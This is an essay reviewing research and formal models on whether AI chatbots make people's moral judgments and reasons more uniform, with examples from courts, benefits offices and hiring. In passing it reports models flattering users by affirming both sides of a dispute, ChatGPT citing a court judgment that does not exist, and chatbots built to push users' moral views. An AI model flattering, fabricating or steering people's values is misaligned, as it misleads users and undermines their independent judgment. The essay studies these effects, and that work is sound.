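# Homogenisation of AI moral reasoning and its influence on human decisions in advice, courts and public administration

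## What the concern is and the steps it depends on

Moral homogenisation is a fall in the variety of moral judgments, or of the reasons behind them, across a group of people or AI models. Researchers have begun to ask whether large language models could cause it among people. Large language models ("models" below), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in ordinary language. People, including some judges and officials, ask them moral questions. If models give similar answers and people accept those answers, the range of moral views in a population could narrow.

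A Colombian court case gives an example of such a question. At the end of January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had to decide whether an autistic child should be exempt from therapy fees. The parents had a limited income, according to CBS News' *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling on child's medical rights case*. Padilla asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether an autistic child is exempt from such fees and whether charging them is a barrier to health care. He ruled for the child and copied the answers into his judgment. The answers took up two of its seven pages, according to Juan David Gutiérrez's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

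A benefits officer may have to decide whether to reclaim an overpayment from a family that has already spent it. A manager may have to decide whether to dismiss a worker for missing shifts to nurse a parent. Like Padilla, each has a rule to apply and a hardship that is a reason not to apply it. On their own, some officers and managers would be strict and others lenient. If they all consult the same chatbot first, those differences may shrink, but whether they do depends on much besides the chatbot.

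### A chain of four claims

The concern rests on four claims:

1. Models give similar moral judgments.
2. People and officials follow them.
3. The effects add up to less variety across a population.
4. That loss is bad.

Statements of the concern tend not to separate these claims. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026), for instance, combines the first three in its concern that a single algorithmic framework will gradually narrow the moral outlooks that different cultures and individuals bring to shared problems. Anthropic raises a version of the same concern in the constitution it wrote to guide its model, Claude. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have an "outsized effect on society", and the company wants to avoid "a homogenization of views". It describes Claude's answers as "more like policies than individual choices". For example,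 a model's tendency towards harsh advice affects everybody who asks, not just one person as a friend's advice would.

It is worth taking the claims apart, because a different kind of evidence bears on each.

Researchers test whether models judge alike by giving them the same dilemmas or survey questions and comparing their answers with each other and with people's. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put questions from two international values surveys to one older model, GPT-4o-mini, in the languages of the countries surveyed. The model almost uniformly condemned claiming benefits one is not entitled to, whatever the language. Its answers on political violence varied more from country to country than those of real populations did. So even a single model can appear to make moral judgements more uniform on one topic and more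 varied on another.

Comparisons between models do not give a clear picture either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models rely on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Measurement is also a problem. If two models both condemn torture for fun, that is not evidence of monoculture, so an analyst has to decide how much agreement to expect even without monoculture. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on that choice.

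Differences between models matter less, though, if most people use the same one. The Next Web (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of US adults, 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Microsoft's Copilot. One popular model that answers moral questions consistently could have much of the effect that the first claim attributes to many models.

Testing whether people follow the advice requires experiments in which people judge a case before and after hearing from a model, as well as records of what people ask in practice. Chatbots are widely used. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work and that one adult in ten uses them for emotional support, though neither figure counts moral questions specifically. Most people say they would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but a Wharton study described in Penn Today's *Would you trust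 AI for ethical advice?* (2026) found that attitudes change once people see the advice. Earlier research on advice in general suggests that people adopt only about 20% to 30% of what others tell them, whereas *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterargument.

A person who reverses a moral judgment after receiving advice may find the adviser's argument convincing, or may adopt the new judgment simply because the adviser holds it, which philosophers call moral deference. The reason matters because, although the verdict is the same, only the person who was convinced can defend it afterwards.

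Much less evidence bears directly on the third claim, that the effects add up. Testing it requires measuring how much a whole group disagrees before and after its members use AI, or reasoning from formal models of shared advice. The claim also does not follow directly from the first two, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites tests by Cheng and colleagues in which models tended to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If a landlord and a tenant each described their quarrel to such a model, both would feel vindicated and still disagree as much as before.

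The last claim is a matter of value, so no experiment can settle it. It needs philosophical argument about what moral variety is good for. Some of that argument concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share parts or training data. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

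### Shift and spread

Homogenisation is a loss of spread, meaning that the members of a group come to differ less from one another in their moral views. Much confusion about the third claim comes from mistaking a shift, which is a change in the group's average view, for homogenisation.

Suppose five people rate how acceptable an act is, from 1 to 10, and answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their average is 5 and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 2. If a chatbot persuades each of them to go up by two points, the ratings become 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The average rises to 7, but they disagree as much as before. If instead the chatbot's own answer is 5 and each person moves halfway towards it, the ratings become 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. The average is still 5, but the standard deviation has fallen to 1. A study that reported only averages would show the chatbot's influence in the first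 case but not in the second.

Many experiments on AI and morality report mainly averages, and they often measure a lean towards one of two ways of judging. Deontological judgment goes by duties and rules, while utilitarian judgment goes by the total effect on people's well-being. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. A utilitarian system would recommend whatever leads to the fewest casualties. A deontological one would keep to a rule such as never intentionally sacrificing a passenger or a pedestrian, even if more people died. One person can lean towards both, so the researchers scored the two leanings separately, using answers to 20 dilemmas.

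They then built two chatbots, one programmed with deontological principles and the other with utilitarian ones, and had 124 people discuss the dilemmas with one of them. The two groups' scores were level at the start. After the conversations, each group had moved towards its chatbot's principles, and the groups differed by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviations on both scores.

That is a large shift, and good evidence that people can be influenced. If anything, though, it is evidence against homogenisation. The two groups had been alike on average and now differed, so the 124 people as a whole had become more varied, unless opinions within each group converged a lot. A single chatbot for everyone would not have split them this way. How far influence narrows the range of opinion in a population therefore depends on how alike the advisers are, so the third claim in the chain depends heavily on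 the first.

A smaller experiment has the same limit. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and others with a neutral one. Their judgments became stricter or more lenient depending on which way the chatbot pushed, and the neutral conversations did not change them. In both experiments, researchers had set up the chatbots to take a particular position. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, though it may still have leanings. Lyu and colleagues suggest that even modest changes in individuals could accumulate across a population. This is plausible as a claim about shift, but it leaves open what would happen to spread.

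### Verdicts and reasons

The reasons people give can also become less varied even when their verdicts don't change. Padilla, for example, would quite likely have reached the same result without ChatGPT, because the lower court had already found for the child and his judgment cited a Constitutional Court decision in a very similar case. But more than a quarter of the text explaining the result came from the chatbot. If a hundred judges did the same, the outcomes might not change, while the explanations that lawyers and later courts read grew more alike.

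AI models sometimes leave a whole class of reasons out of their answers. Scholars from four American universities tested 14 models on real ethical questions, some from ChatGPT conversations and some from members of faith communities. According to Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism*, most of the models rarely included religious perspectives, although many people surveyed expected them to. A believer and an atheist might both accept advice to forgive a debt, but if the advice never mentions a religious reason for forgiving, the believer has lost something that counting verdicts would not reveal.

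Stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to a model's choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) covers 13 models, all of which were far more consistent from one dilemma to the next than people are. Some gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that fit a much cruder level of reasoning. Comparing only the models' choices can therefore give a different picture of how alike they are than comparing only their explanations.

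### The general case that models flatten thought

The broadest statement of the concern extends well beyond morality. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that these models make people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning more alike. The article, an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, synthesises existing research from linguistics, psychology, cognitive science and computer science, including some of their own, and reports no new experiment.

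The mechanism they propose starts with training. A model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it favours what is common over what is rare, and the text it learns from over-represents dominant languages and outlooks. Later training, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer, reduces the variety further. People then adopt the model's phrasing and framing in their own writing, some of that writing becomes training data for the next models, and the process repeats. Books and schools spread common ideas as well, but a reader has to work through a book's argument and adapt it, whereas a model supplies a finished one. Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that even people who never use chatbots would feel pressure to conform if everyone around them spoke and thought in a certain way.

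The support for the three parts is uneven, but it is strong for language. Another study led by Sourati, an early version of which the opinion paper cites, analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting cut the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The rewritten texts largely kept their original meaning, however, so a more uniform style does not necessarily mean that people's views have become more alike.

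On perspective, Sourati and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 answered a values survey and a moral questionnaire a thousand times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those of people in rich Western societies. This is the part of the paper closest to moral judgment. A thousand runs of one model are in some ways like a thousand interviews with the same person, so the low variation is not very surprising. It matters if a thousand people consult that model, but it doesn't show whether a different model would give similar answers.

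On reasoning, the paper cites experiments in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. These experiments used creative tasks, so they don't establish whether the same happens when people think about what they owe a sick parent.

The feedback loop is the most speculative part of the concern. University of Copenhagen researchers tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that every model's answers were more uniform than Google search results, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement*. But the newer models gave more varied answers than the older ones, whereas a tightening loop would make answers less varied. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking and that too much diversity hinders coordination and communication.

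### What institutions add

All of this concerns individuals who ask a chatbot and then make up their own minds. When an official asks, the answer can bind people who never consulted a chatbot, and it carries the authority of the office. Institutions also handle cases in bulk. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue. Librarians reading the books one by one would have disagreed about the borderline ones, but the chatbot's yes-or-no answers hid which books were borderline. Similarly, when a hiring manager asks a model which applicant is most "qualified", the word could mean productive, good with colleagues or fit to lead, and the model may use one meaning without mentioning the others.

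Precedent can then entrench the result, because later courts have to work with an earlier court's reading of a contested word. Some judges deliberately decide cases on narrow grounds for this reason. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that if all courts adopt the same system, they will all make the same mistakes, which can leave them worse off even if that system is more accurate than any alternative.

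Institutions, however, have safeguards that a private conversation with a chatbot lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that institutions normally settle disputed terms through procedures with traceable reasoning and identifiable authors, and that people can appeal the outcome or turn to a rival authority. Padilla's use of ChatGPT became known because he disclosed it, and critics could examine the answers line by line. Gutiérrez put the same four questions to ChatGPT again and got slightly different replies; when he asked for supporting case law, it cited a judgment that did not exist. In August 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court declined to hold a judge's use of ChatGPT unconstitutional, reasoning that it had not replaced judicial decision-making. According to a summary by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the country's later guidelines require courts to verify and disclose AI output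 and forbid them to let it replace human reasoning.

These checks work only as long as the people applying them think independently. An appeal offers little protection if the higher court asks the same model the same question as the lower court did, and a panel of three judges is a weaker check if all three have read the same chatbot's answer.

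## What formal models say about shared advice

A formal model is a set of assumptions, written as equations or run as a computer simulation. Researchers can use one to calculate how much a panel loses when all its members have read the same answer. The model's builder decides how the people in it behave, so the model is not evidence of how real people behave. But it can show whether similar advice would reduce variety under those assumptions, and roughly by how much.

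### How advice changes spread

Suppose a person's view on some question is a number, x, and the person then hears advice, a. Someone who moves a fraction w of the way towards the advice ends up at

(1 − w)x + wa

The weight w that a person gives to advice ranges from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright). In earlier research on advice-taking, w was about 0.2 to 0.3. This example uses 0.3 and assumes that people's views start with a standard deviation of 1.

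If everybody hears the same advice, the term wa is the same for each person. It can move the average opinion, but it adds nothing to the differences between people, all of which shrink to 0.7 of their previous size. The spread is now 0.70, whether the chatbot's advice is wise or foolish.

If the advice differs from person to person, the calculation needs the variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

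new variance = (1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

Here s is the spread of people's views, t is the spread of the advice, and r is the correlation between a person's view and the advice that person gets. Suppose s and t are both 1 and r is 0, as if everyone had asked a random stranger. Then the new variance is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the spread is about 0.76. So most of the narrowing, from 1 to 0.76, comes from taking advice at all, and the rest, from 0.76 to 0.70, comes from everyone having the same adviser. For the spread to stay at 1, the spread of the strangers' advice would have to be about 2.4 times that of the views.

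The gap grows with repeated consultation. If people seek advice five times, each time starting from the view they last reached, a single unchanging adviser reduces the spread of their views to 0.17, while five random strangers reduce it only to 0.45.

If advice mirrors each user's view, so that a equals x, nobody moves and the spread stays at 1. A chatbot whose answer lies halfway between the user's view and a fixed view of its own would leave the spread at 0.85. Records of real conversations are needed to establish how far chatbots mirror people, but the degree of mirroring matters because, under this equation, sycophancy helps preserve the spread of views, whatever its other faults.

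The effect of repeated advice depends on whether people start each consultation from the view they held after the last one. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes a standard alternative, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people have a fixed innate opinion that continues to influence the opinions they express. On that assumption, a single unchanging adviser reduces the spread to 0.70 and no further, however often people ask. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adapts this idea to an AI system that learns each user's values. Such a system pulls people towards their earlier views, which would tend to preserve the differences between them but slow any change of mind.

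The equation also gives everyone the same w. If half the population never consults the chatbot, identical advice still narrows the overall spread of opinion (to 0.86, if the advice matches the average view), unless the advice is so extreme that the gap it creates between users and non-users outweighs the narrowing among users. With these numbers, the advice would have to lie more than three standard deviations from the average view.

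### Why a better adviser can make a panel worse

If five judges each decide 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time, because the verdict is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same case.

If all five judges follow the same adviser in every case, and it is right 80% of the time, each judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the panel's falls from 84% to 80% because all five votes now repeat one opinion. The panel would gain only if the adviser were right more than 83.7% of the time. This threshold rises with the size of the panel. It is 78.4% for three judges, so the same adviser would help them, and 92.2% for eleven.

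Always following the adviser is an extreme assumption. The table shows what happens if each of the five judges follows the adviser in some cases, picked at random, and decides alone in the rest.

| Share of cases in which a judge follows the adviser | Each judge is right | The panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83.7% |
| 30% | 73% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 82.6% |
| All | 80% | 80.0% |

A little reliance helps slightly, but harm begins at about 40%. The individual judges keep improving throughout the table, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the harm.

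The panel also loses disagreement as a warning signal. Five independent judges are unanimous in only about 17% of cases, and they are right in almost 99% of those. Five judges who share one adviser are always unanimous, and they are wrong in one case in five.

This example assumes that judges make mistakes independently and that each case has a right answer. Judges who studied the same textbooks already share some of their mistakes, so a common adviser reduces their independence by less. The second assumption is plausible when the question is whether a statute exempts a child from fees, but much less obvious when a manager is deciding whether to dismiss a worker who missed shifts to nurse a parent. If there is no right answer, "70% right" is meaningless and only the spread equation still applies.

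### Firms that share an algorithm

The best-known formal result on monoculture, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), concerns hiring. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

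Sharing an algorithm hurts the firm that hires second, because it gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranks the candidates independently instead, it will often get an independent evaluator's first choice, who is better on average under the theorem's assumptions. A firm will therefore give up independent ranking only if the algorithm is sufficiently more accurate.

As the algorithm's accuracy rises, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. The firm would do better if the rival used a human evaluator too, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. When the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Both still end up worse off than if neither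 used it, even though neither has made a mistake and no unexpected shock has occurred.

The losses in the worked examples are small. In one, with three candidates, the firms together are about 4% worse off than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result also depends on how ranking errors arise. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that it always holds under one standard description of these errors, but that sharing an algorithm makes no difference under another. In some cases with 15 candidates, a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

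The work above left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms choosing selfishly always secure at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and advisers. They call this reassuring. Half is still a lot to lose, but it is the worst case, and the losses in the examples above are far smaller. The condition their proof requires matters more for moral advice. Roughly, an adviser must be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If advice is systematically biased, the guarantee weakens, and with enough bias it disappears.

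A bigger obstacle to applying these results to moral questions is that the firms do badly because they compete for the same people, and once one firm has hired a candidate, the other can't. People making moral judgments don't compete in this way. A judge who exempts one family from fees doesn't prevent another judge from exempting the next. The panel example, in which several people pool their judgment on one case, is closer to what courts and ethics committees do.

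*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writing with a language model's help and reaches a similar conclusion without assuming scarcity. Each writer weighs the benefits of conforming against the value of sounding distinctive, but ignores how their distinctiveness also benefits other writers. As a result, every writer who conforms at all conforms more than is best for the group, and this excess does not necessarily shrink as the group grows. The conclusion assumes that people benefit from other people's distinctiveness, which is easy to accept for prose style but harder to establish for moral disagreement.

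### Being rejected by everyone

The firms' losses are only one side of hiring. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the people being judged, and ask how often the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. They call this outcome homogenisation, and they measure it as a ratio:

share of people whom every decider fails ÷ share expected if the deciders were independent

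Suppose the same people apply to three benefits offices, and each office rejects 20% of them. If the offices decide independently, an applicant has a 0.8% chance of being rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same system, and it treats each applicant the same way every time, that chance is 20%, or 25 times as high, even though each office still rejects 20% of applicants.

But a ratio above 1 does not prove that the deciders share anything. Suppose one applicant in ten plainly fails to qualify and every office sees this, while the offices judge the other applicants independently and each still rejects 20% overall. About 10% of applicants are then rejected by all three, and the ratio is nearly 13 with no common system. Jo raised this measurement problem about monoculture in general.

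Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared systems that differed in what they shared. In one series of experiments, they trained sets of simple systems to predict things such as whether someone has a job or health insurance. The systems in some sets learned from exactly the same records, while those in other sets learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally made the systems fail the same individuals more often, though not in every comparison. Checking each system's accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because error rates were almost identical. Comparing results by racial group would not have revealed it either, because the effect was much stronger for individuals than for groups.

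Sharing a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how similar systems' failures were. When systems had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those that shared no foundation model failed most alike, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suspect that those systems had all learned quirks of the same small photo collection, whereas the foundation model had been trained on a much wider range of images. In tests on text, where every system used the same foundation model, failures overlapped most when developers left that model unchanged and trained only a thin layer on top. Two products built on the same language model will therefore not necessarily fail the same people.

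The harm done by a high ratio depends on what the deciders are handing out. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, and a candidate the first firm narrowly rejects is next in line at the second. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that agreement between rankings makes matching more efficient, although it can widen inequality if the rankings agree more closely about one group than another.

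That defence works for jobs because the number of jobs is fixed. It is weaker for offices that waive a debt whenever the hardship seems bad enough. A family that applies to three such offices has three chances if they judge differently, but may have only one if they all use the same chatbot. A defender of consistency could reply that a family shouldn't get relief just because it asked often enough.

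Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that using a single algorithm wastes information that several would have captured, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of those it replaces. A single system that combined all of them could do at least as well as they did together, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

### When models learn from people who learned from models

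The examples so far assume that the adviser never changes, so they leave out the feedback loop that Sourati and colleagues describe, in which chatbots influence people's writing and that writing becomes training data. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes the article themselves. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, but it still adds the chatbot's list to the material that later systems draw on. The same thing happens when journalists all rely on Google's top results, but AI makes it much easier.

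*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) formally models how such a loop could affect beliefs. In the model, many people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and also consults an AI adviser, whose estimate is based on everyone's beliefs. People treat the adviser as an independent source, but its estimate already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The adviser then learns from these overconfident beliefs and passes them on again.

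Everything turns on whether the echo grows or fades. If N is the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI, the critical value is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below this threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but above it, old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group grows more confident in a false belief. With 100 people and one AI, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough for this to happen. However, Qiu and colleagues note that the weights may fall as a group grows, since people may trust a poll of millions less than a talk with five friends. The result also assumes that people never notice the double counting. Fact-checking, or an AI that learns from sources other than its users, would counteract the effect.

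They also ran a simulation in ordinary language. A hundred simulated people held opinions on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On every topic the group converged on a view near one end of the scale, even where opinion started out balanced. But a single small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played all hundred people and the authority, so some of the agreement may come from that model's own tendencies.

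The same researchers also analysed about 740,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Over the year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. This variety turned downwards around the dates when new versions were introduced, but the researchers say they aren't certain why.

In two other formal models, the danger comes from how much effort people put into learning. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, lets people choose between learning traditionally and using a cheaper AI that gives mostly typical answers. He treats the latest 100 samples of what people have learned as public knowledge. When the AI route is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it has no price advantage. "Truth" here means the whole range of what there is to know, including rare ideas,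 so a source that omits rare ideas moves people away from the truth by definition. People in the simulation can also decide that unusual knowledge is worth paying for, which slows or prevents the collapse.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how accurate AI advice can erode general knowledge. A good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the case at hand, and people who work a case out for themselves produce some of each. A manager who thinks hard about a worker with a sick parent settles that case and also comes away with an argument that colleagues can use. If an AI supplies a reliable verdict, the manager has less reason to make the effort, and the colleagues never get the argument. Each decision is better at the time, but the stock of general knowledge shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their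 effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back, although the result depends on it. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated data in an extension of their model, and find that some general knowledge then survives. In the case of morality, the objection raises the question of whether a chatbot that produces a new moral argument has added to general knowledge, or whether only people who have thought the argument through can do that.

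*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations by Collins and colleagues that offer a remedy. The simulations start from Rogers' paradox, a puzzle about cultural evolution. Copying other people takes less effort than learning for oneself, yet a population that can copy ends up no better off, because copiers displace the people who check whether the world has changed. The paradox remains when an AI that tracks the population's average is added, but disappears if people can override the AI and learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. This works when people can see the failure, as with a wrong weather forecast, but bad moral advice often fails without anyone noticing, especially if everyone nearby took the same advice.

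### Temporary disagreement among inquirers

Philosophers of science studied a related danger well before chatbots. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one that is actually better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try it and, by bad luck, both get slightly discouraging results. After all four share their findings, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody tries it, and they get no further evidence about it. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other optimist's result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56%, and she would have kept trying the new treatment.

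In computer simulations of such groups, those in which everyone saw everyone's results settled faster but more often chose the worse option. Groups arranged in a ring, in which each member saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. Adding one researcher whose results everybody could see, the arrangement most like a shared chatbot, made a ring less reliable, though still more reliable than a group in which everyone saw everyone's results. Zollman concludes that the number of connections lowers reliability, rather than the presence of somebody at the centre.

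Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran these simulations with a wider range of settings and found that isolation helps only on hard problems, with few researchers, little data and two options that are almost equally good. In the original simulations, the treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. With six researchers, the ring lost its advantage once the better treatment worked 53% of the time. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group was right in 99.1% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977.

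Rosenstock and colleagues still support the more modest claim that a group does better if its members disagree for a while, so that nobody drops a good option too early. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) notes that a community also suffers if it takes too long to agree on a successful theory, so the disagreement has to end at some stage.

This argument also applies to moral questions when the answer depends partly on consequences that people can only discover by trying different policies. If every benefits office follows the same advice and reclaims every overpayment, no one finds out whether forgiving some of them would have encouraged carelessness or just kept families housed. Offices that followed different policies for a few years would produce that evidence. The argument gives no reason to keep disagreeing once the evidence is available, and it doesn't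 apply to moral disputes that no evidence could settle.

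## Whether a narrower range of moral views would be a loss

Zollman's researchers needed to disagree only until the evidence came in. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought disagreement was worth having even where one side is plainly right, and he gives several reasons in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859).

### Mill's case for disagreement

Mill argues that an unpopular view may be true, and that people who silence it assume they cannot be wrong. More often, he thinks, each side has part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilised society when nearly every educated person admired it. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth overall than his opponents, but right about the value of a simple life, which they had missed.

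Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged hold it as what Mill calls "dead dogma". They forget the reasons for it and, in time, much of what it means. Mill describes Christians who sincerely believe they should give all they have to the poor, but copy their neighbours in deciding how far to act on that belief. Such beliefs also give way easily when somebody argues against them.

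Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where students can understand geometry without meeting anyone who denies it, because all the argument is on one side. In morals and politics, he estimates, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the arguments for rival opinions. Suppose every manager in a company accepts a chatbot's advice not to fire a worker who missed shifts to nurse a parent, and the advice is right. If none of them has heard the complaint of the colleagues who covered those shifts, they don't know why the advice is right, and the first person to make that complaint forcefully might change their minds.

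Mill was writing about laws and public opinion that stop people from speaking. A chatbot doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so his argument about silencing true opinions applies to it only weakly. His other arguments apply better, because they are about what happens when people don't hear the opposing case, for whatever reason. He feared open conflict between parts of the truth less than "the quiet suppression of half of it".

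Mill's argument also requires each serious view to have able defenders whom other people hear, which is different from a wide spread of opinion. Shared advice could reduce the standard deviation of a population's views by 30% and still leave every view with a defender. The spread could also stay the same while people lost the ability to argue for what they believe. The variety of reasons people can give is closer to what Mill valued than the spread of their opinions.

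A chatbot might help people hear objections to their views. Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, but where no such opponents exist, he recommended inventing them and giving them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A chatbot can do this for anyone who asks for the strongest case against its advice.

### Errors that everybody shares

Another argument starts from moral uncertainty, since people can't be sure which of their moral views are mistaken. When views vary, somebody probably already rejects any given mistake, and their objections give others a reason to look again that they wouldn't have if everybody shared the mistake.

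However, Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions, because the outcomes trace directly back to a single ranking. The same is true of a shared chatbot. Researchers can test one model on ten thousand cases, which they could never do with ten thousand officials, and its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once.

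A single system is easier to correct when people already recognise the fault. An investigator who tests a model for racial discrimination, for example, applies a standard that did not come from the model. But if the moral standard itself is mistaken and the investigators share it, the model will pass their tests. Reliance on a single system may therefore make mistaken standards harder to notice.

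Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that bad luck can turn everyone away from the better option, as it did with Zollman's researchers. They prove that if people always pick the option with the better record so far, a population that shares one record is more likely to be wrong in the long run about which option is better than a population split into groups that each see only their own record.

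They also explain why the danger may be small in practice. Online platforms deliberately try out options that look second best, and even without that, a small share of people who like risks or ignore the recommendation can provide the missing trials. If the same holds for benefits offices, a few that decide differently might be enough. This argument therefore justifies much less variety than Mill's does.

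### Skills that people stop using

Moral judgment may also be a skill that fades without practice. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues this about soldiers and automated weapons. Following Aristotle, she holds that people learn to judge well by judging repeatedly, seeing what happens and being corrected by those with better judgment. If machines decide when to use force, soldiers lose that practice and, with it, the skill, which she calls moral deskilling.

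Vallor thinks it would be a loss even if machines decided as well as people or better. People regret the disappearance of craft skills even though factory goods are just as useful, and she considers moral skills far more valuable. She also argues that a person must have made many decisions of a given kind to be fit to overrule one, so an army that automates such decisions will eventually have nobody qualified to check the machines. The same would apply to a senior benefits officer who reviews a chatbot's recommendations but has never decided a hardship case alone.

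This is a prediction, and there is little evidence for it. Vallor herself notes that computers have often freed workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks, so whether a technology reduces skill depends on how people use it. *TWCF Project Description*, an undated research plan from the Australian National University, proposes experiments to test the link between automation and moral skill, because the technologies were too new for a long-term study. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions are able to do than by stunting individuals.

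Moral deskilling would happen even if officers relied on a hundred different chatbots, because they would still get out of practice. It matters for the variety of moral views because an officer who has lost the skill of moral judgment can no longer offer an independent opinion. Vallor prefers to automate only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong. In other cases, she would use AI to point out morally important facts and let a person decide.

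### The case for agreement

Much of the variety in moral judgment benefits no one. Suppose two benefits officers rank families by hardship in the same order, but one waives the debts of the worst-off 20% and the other those of the worst-off 60%. If files are assigned at random, whether two in every five families must repay depends only on which officer gets their file. The officers do not debate where the cutoff should be, and families made to repay by the stricter officer never learn that the other would have waived their debts.

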